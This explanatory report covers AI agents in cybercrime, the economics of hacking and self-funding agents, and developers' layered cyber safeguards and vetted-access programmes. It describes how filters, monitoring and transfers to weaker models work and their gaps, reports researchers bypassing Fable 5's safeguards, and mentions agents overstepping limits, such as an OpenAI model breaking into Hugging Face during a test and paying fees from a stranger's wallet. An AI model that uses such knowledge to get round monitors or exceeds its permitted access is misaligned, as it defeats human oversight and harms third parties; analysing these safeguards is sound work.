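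CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a person named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, with almost no further guidance. The agent found a flaw and exploited it after 90 minutes. Most published tests measure agents in this arrangement, which now works on some real victims.

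The FBI issued its widest warning so far on 5 December 2026. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns using AI have hit organisations worldwide since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. The FBI had already warned about ARTEX in November, and it now calls the tool one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The tools it describes automate everything from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the work.

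The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Switzerland's cyber security agency has confirmed only five attacks involving agents, but these are identified incidents.

A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the software on 8 October. Nobody knows how many belonged to criminals, because researchers and professional testers also use ARTEX.

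Sceptics have good reason to be careful with these reports, because many come from companies that sell protection, and an AI attack gets more attention than an ordinary one. Axios also found researchers who said that early AI-assisted attacks were full of basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left inside malicious software. But those mistakes are often how researchers discover that an agent was involved. Criminals who hide their tools better are less likely to appear in the reports, so the public cases probably make criminal agents look rarer and clumsier than they are.

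### More attacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks that developers originally built for authorised testing. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that ARTEX was the framework attracting the most attention and was reportedly behind an October incident at the European Commission.

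The agency found that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and said the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. But agents work faster than people, search a target exhaustively, adjust immediately when something fails, and are cheap to run against many organisations at once. They can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

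The NCSC said that good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them, though it warned that later frameworks might be built for stealth. The NCSC's assessment fits the weak scores for evading detection that Irregular measured in GPT-6 Astra, and helps explain why attackers do well against neglected systems but not against the best-defended ones.

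Attacks that use AI can increase without an increase in attacks overall, because criminals may be using agents for break-ins they would have carried out anyway. Part of the increase probably also comes from better recognition of AI use. Once agencies publish the traces that a framework leaves behind, victims can identify attacks that they would earlier have recorded as ordinary ones.

Figures from Japan avoid this problem because they count breaches whatever tools the intruder used. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble*, a November 2026 article from Nippon.com. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Substitution can't explain an increase that large. However, 16 days is a short period, and one campaign against a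 popular product can produce hundreds of reports. AI involvement in many of the breaches is also suspected but not confirmed.

In a third series, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. The count doesn't show who or what found the flaws, and it can rise because defenders get better at noticing attacks. It also measures a different part of the problem from the NCSC's warning. Most criminals don't need a zero-day. In the same month, attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print management product PaperCut, compile lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations.

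Together, these reports suggest that attacks probably did increase in the autumn of 2026. Agents are a plausible cause because the increase followed the release of free frameworks and affected the old, neglected weaknesses that cheap searching should expose first. No published study has separated their effect from that of other causes, such as a few unusually widespread flaws.

### More profit

A criminal's income depends on the number of victims, the share who pay, and how much they pay. Agents clearly help increase the number of victims. But if a gang doubles its victims from 100 to 200 while the share who pay falls from 23% to 11%, it collects 22 payments instead of 23. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. Those figures predate the attacks described here, so they can't show how agents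 have affected income, but they do show that criminals don't automatically earn more as their tools improve.

Agents could still raise profits without raising income, because they reduce costs. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Bernardone that AI makes it cheaper for ransomware crews to do work that used to need a specialist. According to Axios, a lone hacker used AI to complete an attack on cloud systems in 72 hours, when it would normally have taken weeks. If the attack earned as much as it would have without AI, the hacker's income per hour was several times higher. A gang that no longer has to share its ransoms with a hired expert also keeps more of each one.

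Cheaper break-ins may benefit the first criminals to use agents more than those who follow. If hundreds of people can each break into 100 companies for $5,000, the price of stolen access should fall, much as duplicate reports reduce what a bounty agent earns. Extortionists would then pay less for access and might keep most of the gain. Some victims would still refuse to pay, however, and only a limited number of people can launder large sums.

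Cryptocurrency theft should offer the clearest evidence about profit, because the proceeds are visible on a public blockchain. Chainalysis counted over $3.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2025. A single theft from the exchange Bybit in February, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, made up about $1.5 billion of this. The thieves compromised a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and then tricked Bybit's staff into approving the transfer, rather than finding a flaw in a smart contract. In 2024, thefts of private keys, the secret codes that control wallets, accounted for 44% of the value stolen.

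The kind of theft that agents carried out on simulated contracts is therefore only part of the criminal market. Much of the rest depends on deceiving people or stealing their keys. Agents may help with that too, but the contract benchmarks don't measure it.

Chainalysis also put losses from unverified contracts at $36.7 million. The developers of these contracts haven't published readable source code, so an attacker has to work backwards from the machine code. Language models can speed up that work, so these thefts are a reasonable place to look for AI use. Even if agents had carried out all of them, they would have taken only about 1% of the total stolen in 2025.

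Establishing that an agent was involved is also hard. A blockchain records what a transaction did, but not whether a person or a model designed it. A fast attack or a series of similar thefts from obscure contracts may suggest an agent, but a skilled programmer with ordinary scripts could produce the same pattern. The Anthropic and Google cases have much firmer evidence, because investigators had records of the agent's work or the files on its server, but they published nothing about the money.

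Criminals' continued use of agents is some evidence of higher profits, since they presumably wouldn't run them at a loss. But many of them are still trying out new tools, and XBOW kept its agent running while it earned less in bounties than it cost. Some criminals also run their models on stolen accounts, so they would continue even if the income were too low to cover an honest operator's bill.

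## Is hacking the earliest profitable use of autonomous agents?

The answer depends on what counts as a profitable use. The claim could be about any of these:

- the first sales of a product built on agents
- the first unattended work that earned more than it cost
- the first agent that paid for its own running
- the first large market for agents' work

One can happen without the others. A company can sell agents that lose money for their users, and an agent can do profitable work for years while a person pays its running costs and keeps the income.

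Before agents were very good at hacking, people were already arguing that it could be profitable. In *AI Hacking Agents Will Outperform Humans* (2024), Thacker predicted that an agent able to find even 5% of vulnerabilities would make a lot of money across all bounty programmes. He later helped build a hacking agent. In *AI Replication* (2024), Rohlf compared ways for an agent to cover its own costs and noted that one large bounty could pay for several months of computing.

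The argument that hacking is the earliest profitable use of autonomous agents rests on five claims: a machine can check whether a hack worked, failed attempts cost little, many attempts can run at once, whoever pays doesn't need to trust the worker, and a criminal doesn't need the target's consent.

### How well hacking suits an agent

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), argues that models can become very good at tasks they can practise, meaning tasks that can be restarted, attempted many times and scored automatically. A copied blockchain meets these conditions, and its balance shows whether an exploit took any money. Ordinary software often allows a similar test, such as whether the agent can delete a project it has no right to delete.

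But a working exploit doesn't guarantee a payment. Bounty programmes accepted only 19 of the 77 genuine vulnerabilities that FireCompass reported, and JadePuffer's agent may have demanded payment to an address it had invented. An agent also can't reset a live website after a failed attempt, which may crash the site or alert its owner. Automatic checks therefore help an agent find flaws more than they help it earn money. Hacking still has an advantage over much office work, where no program can check whether the result is good.

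Mistakes also matter less in hacking than in most jobs. An accountant who got one tax return in ten wrong would soon lose all their clients. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

That is true of income, but profit can fall further. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and pays $150 when it works. If it always works, the profit is $50. If it fails 10% of the time, average income falls to $135 and profit to $35, a drop of 30%. The claim is close to right only when an attempt costs very little compared with its payout. A search can then stay profitable at a much higher failure rate. GPT-5 found nothing in 2,847 of 2,849 smart contracts and still covered its model costs, because each attempt cost only $1.22.

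A bounty hunter can tolerate fewer errors than a thief, because false findings either take time to check or damage the hunter's standing with the platform. A thief has no such standing to protect, although a failed attempt can warn the victim.

Running many attempts at once is easy. In September 2026 one hacker ran agents against more than 1,200 websites. But running more copies of an agent multiplies its losses as well as its profits, and competing agents often find the same flaws. In the search of the 2,849 contracts that Xiao and colleagues ran for Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two flaws, apparently the same two, even though rival companies had built the models. An operator can avoid this overlap by searching little-used software or new code, but only until others do the same.

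Parallel attempts also help less with long jobs, because an agent has more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour and completes a ten-hour job half the time. If its chance of failing stays the same from hour to hour, it completes a 40-hour job only about 6% of the time. The payout needed to break even rises from $200 to $6,400, a 32-fold increase for a job four times as long. These payouts are somewhat overstated, because many failed attempts would end early and cost less.

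This objection is now much weaker for the break-in itself. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest network, taking a median of more than 15 hours. However, no published test covers the weeks of negotiation that may follow a ransomware attack.

### Getting paid

Most clients want to know who is doing their work and whether that person is competent, but a bounty programme in principle pays for a proven flaw no matter who found it. Theft from a smart contract needs even less trust because, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises, controlling a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a verified human identity.

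Payment is probably the weakest part of the argument, since HackerOne requires human validation and the best programmes favour hunters with a track record. The investment research firm PitchBook found a similar obstacle in other trades. Its *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) gave 40 agent products an average autonomy score of 3.2 out of 5, and found that agents often stop being autonomous when they lack credentials or a payment requires a person.

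Criminals don't have to follow the platform's rules, but they have other work to do. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes administration, customer management and turning proceeds into usable money as a major barrier to expanding many criminal businesses. An agent that steals cryptocurrency might avoid some of this work by spending it directly on computing, since some AI services accept it. But blockchains are public, so investigators can follow the money to the service provider.

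The final advantage belongs only to criminals, who don't need willing customers. Several agents that tried to earn money legitimately did acceptable work but found almost no customers. Crime has its own risks, since victims fight back and the police may come. Rohlf argues that the threat of arrest doesn't work on an agent because "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." That is true of the model, but so far a person has started nearly every criminal operation, and that person can go to prison.

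Other trades share some of these features.

| Work | What shows that it succeeded | Cost of failure besides computing | Whose agreement the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from smart contracts | The wallet's balance | Usually little | Nobody's |
| Bug bounties | A working exploit, then triage | Checking time and reputation | The programme's |
| Ransomware | The victim's payment | A warned victim | The victim's, under threat |
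| Coding | Tests, then human review | Review time and broken software | An employer's or client's |
| Customer service | The customer's problem is gone | An annoyed customer | An employer's |
| Trading | The account's balance | Money lost on the trade | Another trader's |
| Fraud by message or voice | The victim's payment | Almost nothing | A deceived victim's |

Fraud fits the argument about as well as hacking does, and in one respect better, because a fraudster loses almost nothing when someone ignores a message. Trading results are just as easy to check, but mistakes lose much more money. Coding fits the argument less well than either, but it was the first to make large sums of money.

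### Coding sold first

The earliest sales of autonomous agents were arguably in customer service. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer service software, began charging 99 cents for each conversation its AI resolved. But the early versions mostly answered questions from help pages, so they were barely agents.

Coding agents were the first to bring in very large sums. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to a company announcement quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, Claude Code earned as much in two weeks as HackerOne's programmes paid all their hunters in a year.

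The gap has probably grown since then. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based partly on the company's stock market filing, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 79% of it from usage-based charges. Software made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured early in the year. Even if coding produced only a tenth of the usage-based revenue, that would be $2.6 billion, about 30 times HackerOne's annual payouts. Other office work seems to bring in much less per person. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't code average under $75 a month.

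The sales figures show that coding was the first large market for agents, but not that it was profitable. Sacra also reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the same nine months, and the sales figures don't include how much money customers made from the code.

Someone who thinks hacking came first could object that these sales don't count, because people direct coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in which a person exchanged messages with the model. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study left out automated runs, which are a substantial share of use, so agentic coding as a whole is probably more autonomous than these figures suggest.

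Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a broader range of work. In its sample of nearly a million agent actions, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which suggests that people supervise agents less closely when there are too many steps to follow.

Human approval of individual steps had already become mostly a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced human approval with the checker as the default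 for most subscribers.

Anthropic earns more when agents run for longer, so it has an interest in this result. But in the same data, users rejected Claude's plan 39% of the time when it presented one before starting work, so they haven't given up control altogether. People still choose the work and judge the result, though they have largely stopped supervising how coding agents do it. Some companies now leave the agents running overnight and review the results in the morning.

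That makes most coding agents supervised, like the agents in the criminal cases where a person chose the target and the agent broke in. If human direction rules out coding as a use of autonomous agents, it also rules out most of the known hacking.

Hacking therefore produced neither the first substantial sales nor the first large market. Only evidence of earlier hacking sales on that scale would change the first conclusion, and it seems unlikely to turn up. The second would be wrong if criminals had earned billions of dollars from agents before coding tools did, but nothing in the known cases suggests this.

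### Work that nobody supervises

Customer service is the strongest rival to hacking as the earliest profitable use of agents that work unattended. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The company estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and would improve its profit by $40 million that year. The assistant could handle refunds and returns without an employee approving each reply.

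These are Klarna's own figures, and in 2025 the company began hiring people for customer service again after quality suffered. But even a small fraction of the estimated saving would have covered the cost of the model. Klarna was using it more than a year before XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking while earning less than it cost to run.

However, Klarna supplied its assistant with customers, ran the business and collected the money. An agent that did the whole job would also have to find the work and receive the payment.

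Ordinary trading programs have made money without supervision for decades, but most follow fixed rules or narrow statistical models, so they aren't agents in the sense used here. Anthropic found that trading cryptocurrency for profit was one of the most autonomous uses of its own models, at 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, but it couldn't tell whether the trades were real or profitable.

In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks, with no person choosing the trades. Four lost money, and the best gained about 22%, but one good result among six could easily be luck. Trading is also riskier than searching for software flaws, because a failed trade loses part of the stake, whereas a failed search usually loses only the cost of running it.

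Criminals may have made money from unattended fraud before they did from unattended hacking. Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI had disrupted cybercrime. The effects they did find were mainly in activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Criminals like some of these schemes because they bring in small amounts of money and need little attention.

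The study suggests that criminals first found AI useful for producing large amounts of text, which needs much less autonomy than breaking into a network. It isn't clear evidence of profitable agents, because a scammer can use a model to write messages without letting it run the scam. The study also left out organised crime groups and states, and it came out in March 2026, before that autumn's wave of agent-driven attacks.

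The best evidence for hacking is still the contract search, but its $218 gain was simulated and excluded the cost of human labour. Nobody has published figures for any proceeds from the September campaign.

Autonomous agents probably made a profit in customer service before they did in hacking, if a company is allowed to supply the customers and collect the money. If the agent has to do everything itself, from finding the work to receiving the payment, there is no convincing public case in any trade. Theft from smart contracts is a strong candidate, because the exploit itself takes the money and the thief doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay. Successful thieves also have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence against crime than against legal work. Investigators could settle the question by recovering an agent's logs and matching them to a wallet that received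 more than the whole operation cost.

### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent that funds itself has to earn enough to keep running, with nobody topping up its account. Sigil, the creator of an open-source agent called automaton, describes its rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Qu and colleagues put the condition as a formula:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

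Income and costs have to be compared over the same period, such as a week. One sale isn't enough if the next comes after the money has run out. Even an agent that covers its costs may depend on an account in someone else's name, and closing that account would stop it however much money it had.

In *OpenLife*, the fullest test so far, researchers in Japan (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents started with $600 and had to earn more before it ran out. None did, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. In June, one agent sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of them had earned on its own initiative.

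That agent, sami, also published its income and spending. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife lists one paid job, building a bot for a client. The spending figure is 79 days multiplied by a daily budget of $30, twice the allowance given in the paper, so the true cost may have been lower. Even at that allowance, the income would have covered only a few days. Two publishing platforms shut down sami's accounts, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids.

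Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Websites are built for humans who can pass identity checks and answer a phone, which made it hard for the agents to find work. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work on their own than at completing assigned tasks. An agent that runs a shop in San Francisco seems to have a similar weakness. It can order stock, set prices and find staff, but *When an AI agent opens a new store* reported that the shop had taken only $2,000 at the time, and one of the founders suggested that the agent lacked a strategic element.

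A smaller experiment in August 2026 showed more clearly the difference between an agent's skill and the demand for its work. In *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent $21.50 in digital dollars and a server that cost about $10 a day. After a month the agent had earned $1.11. It had submitted 50 bounty entries, none of which were rejected and two of which won first place, one against 128 competitors, but nobody had bought anything from it directly.

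The developer then looked for buyers. A registry of services that agents can sell to each other had 15,155 listings but only about $32,000 in sales over 30 days, and one seller of gift cards accounted for 68% of that. The median listing earned two cents a month. This was only one person's agent, and a better one might have succeeded, but the registry's sales figures don't depend on how good the agent was.

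In one apparent success, the owner of an agent called Earendel reports in *I gave my AI agent $50* that it earned $880 in seven days by selling collections of prompts. It had earned only a little over $25 by the fifth day. Nearly all the rest came in the next two days, including one sale of $150, when the largest before that had been $20. Some buyers may have been supporting the experiment rather than paying for the prompts. A week is also too short to show that an agent can keep earning money.

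Bounty hunting should suit a self-funding agent better than these trades, because the buyer has already promised to pay. At HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, one accepted report every 36 days would cover sami's budget of $30 a day. At the same average bounty, FireCompass's accepted reports would have covered its computing costs, but not its reviewers' wages as well. The $218 from the contract search would keep an agent with sami's budget running for a week.

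Crime could remove an agent's need for income. Rohlf points out that an agent able to break into other machines could use their computing power instead of buying its own. The OpenAI model that paid its fees with test tokens from a stranger's wallet did something similar, but OpenAI still paid for its computing.

No agent has yet shown that it can pay for itself over months, by hacking or by anything else. Earendel, which sold documents, has the best claim to having briefly covered its costs. Hacking still looks like one of the more promising routes, because bug bounty programmes offer standing rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. If a public wallet showed that bounty income had paid for an agent's model and server for six months, without help from a person, that would settle the question in hacking's favour. The models in the Japanese experiment were considerably weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra,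 so its results may not hold for long.

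## How closed models restrict hacking

An agent's earnings depend on the model it runs on, and developers don't let everyone use the full hacking ability of their strongest models. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that took over AISI's hardest network for $168 ran without the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies to its public service. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, but only selected organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted.

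### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards because each relies on different information and misses different things.

During training, the developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model can use the conversation, including any files or tool results, to decide whether to refuse, but it can't check who the user is. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a published flaw. If the user has ordinary access, the model may refuse and offer something defensive instead, such as a scanner for affected versions of the software.

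A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while the main model runs and blocks those that look harmful. It has no more information about the user than the main model does, but the developer can replace it or adjust its sensitivity without retraining the main model.

Anthropic passes some flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When Fable 5's filters flag a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the service tells the user. According to Anthropic's help pages, the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. The newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also transfer requests for exploits, penetration testing or scans of compiled programs to Opus 4.8. Anthropic still lets them look for flaws in source code, which a program's owner normally has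 and an outside attacker often lacks. A transfer gives honest users some help without giving criminals more than they could already get from the weaker model.

Monitoring covers more than a single request, which may look harmless even when a week of activity on the same account does not. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It can then close the account, though this may be too late for the first victims. For example, the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 attacked at least 17 organisations.

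Identity checks can show who the user is and where they work, but not what they will do once they have access.

A developer can also delay a model's release or limit it to a few organisations. The developer then doesn't have to judge requests from outsiders, but this also keeps the model from people who would have used it for medicine or accounting.

Users sometimes defeat these safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

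### One request, two kinds of user

A security tester and a criminal can send the same request, so Anthropic sorts security work into four categories to decide what Fable 5's filters should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block for now |
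| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same work can serve defence or attack. Bug bounties and penetration testing, the main legal ways to earn money from hacking, are in the high-risk category. Anthropic accepts that they are ordinary professional work and that their legitimacy depends on who does them and with what authority. But it expects to keep blocking them on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

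Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. For example, defenders regularly practise evading their own security software. Anthropic blocks help with this because it thinks attackers would gain far more from it than defenders would.

Searching for vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, so that owners can fix them, but not flaws that only top experts would notice. This makes sense because blocking help that a criminal can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, and a filter may have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

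### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests about security, of which 1% are malicious. Suppose also that an ordinary filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, while a stricter filter catches 99% but wrongly blocks 20%.

| | Ordinary filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 990 |
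| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Honest requests blocked, out of 99,000 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| Malicious share of everything blocked | 16% | 5% |

Although the ordinary filter is right 95% of the time, it blocks about five honest requests for every malicious one, because honest users far outnumber malicious users.

The stricter filter catches 40 more malicious requests and blocks 14,850 more honest ones, or about 371 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if missing a malicious request does, on average, more than 371 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. That could easily be true when the answer would help someone shut down a hospital, but probably not when the question is about an old, well-known flaw.

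If a provider transfers blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, honest users lose less because they still get an answer. But the block also prevents less harm, because criminals lose only the extra help the stronger model would have given.

Small error rates also disrupt agents more than people asking single questions. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of requests, and its errors are independent, a legitimate job of 20 requests has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a filter that blocks one step of a penetration test is likely to block the next. The interruptions would then be concentrated in certain jobs, which could make little progress.

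Vetted access gives stronger hacking ability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. This helps separate honest users from malicious ones. If half the honest requests in the example move to a vetted service and all the malicious ones stay behind, the filter on the public service blocks 2,475 honest requests instead of 4,950, and the malicious share of blocked requests rises from 16% to 28%. The developer can use a looser filter on the vetted service, as long as few criminals pass the vetting.

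According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's filters block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and this "safety margin" is much larger than in any earlier release.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm.

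Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. That group scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and moving between machines was the technique that best predicted a high score. Technical skill and the number of techniques used were weak predictors. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

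The study's most dangerous user was the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China in November 2025. It scored 100, but dozens of medium-risk users had about as many techniques as its 30, and several low-risk users had more. The group stood out for its agent framework, which connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration testing tools so that Claude could run commands and decide what to try next instead of only giving advice.

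Guru and colleagues conclude that the framework will become the best way to recognise the most dangerous users, as advanced techniques become common among the rest. They base this forecast largely on one case. Across the whole sample, the techniques users asked for were still informative, especially those for working inside a victim's network. Simply using an agent wasn't a useful warning sign, because 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

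The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models because the company can monitor them.

If the forecast is right, filters that judge one request at a time will become less useful, because each step of a dangerous operation can look routine. Anthropic is developing ways to detect activity that runs over many steps. But professional testers also build sophisticated frameworks, so having one is better evidence of what a user can do than of whether they have permission.

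### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was so much more capable than the previous model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said it had the skills of an advanced security researcher, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

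In May, researchers published ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were later taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It measures whether models can turn known flaws in real software into working exploits, but not how well they find new flaws. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results in which Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, solved fewer than 15. These results support Anthropic's caution about exploits, but they also suggest that OpenAI wasn't far behind.

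Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The model cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

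On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company also says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the number found is a poor guide to how much safer the software has become.

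Anthropic never expected the restriction to keep this ability scarce for long. It thought many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The programme gave only a small share of defenders a head start. It included about 200 organisations after the expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools.

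### Fable 5 and the June suspension

The Decoder reported in April that Anthropic planned to try out the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public for $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, though these tests didn't include attempts to evade the filters.

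Three days later, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and write a demonstration exploit for one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

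The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the filter inconvenienced honest users and prevented little additional harm, though it helped get the model back on sale.

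### Vetted access for professionals

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards block. According to its help pages, the programme covers Opus models, so passing the checks doesn't by itself give someone access to Mythos. In June the company said it intended to expand the programme and give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks.

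OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, already existed in April 2026. OpenAI describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. GPT-5.5 refused verified users less often on approved tasks. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model with stricter verification and monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reported that some safeguards against harmful requests remained for verified users.

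The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI says it requires individuals to verify their identity and use hardware security keys, which are physical devices for logging in. The keys help stop criminals from taking over a vetted account and using its extra permissions.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they want to do. It also considers whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and approval isn't automatic. Even approved users don't have reduced safeguards all the time. In its coding app, for example, OpenAI says users have to turn on reduced safeguards for a request.

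Vetted users still need to be monitored. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports limits on access to that earlier model through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about who is using it and why. An identity check might not have excluded someone like Peter Williams, who stole exploits from a defence contractor while he held a senior job there.

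These checks became more important in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" too.

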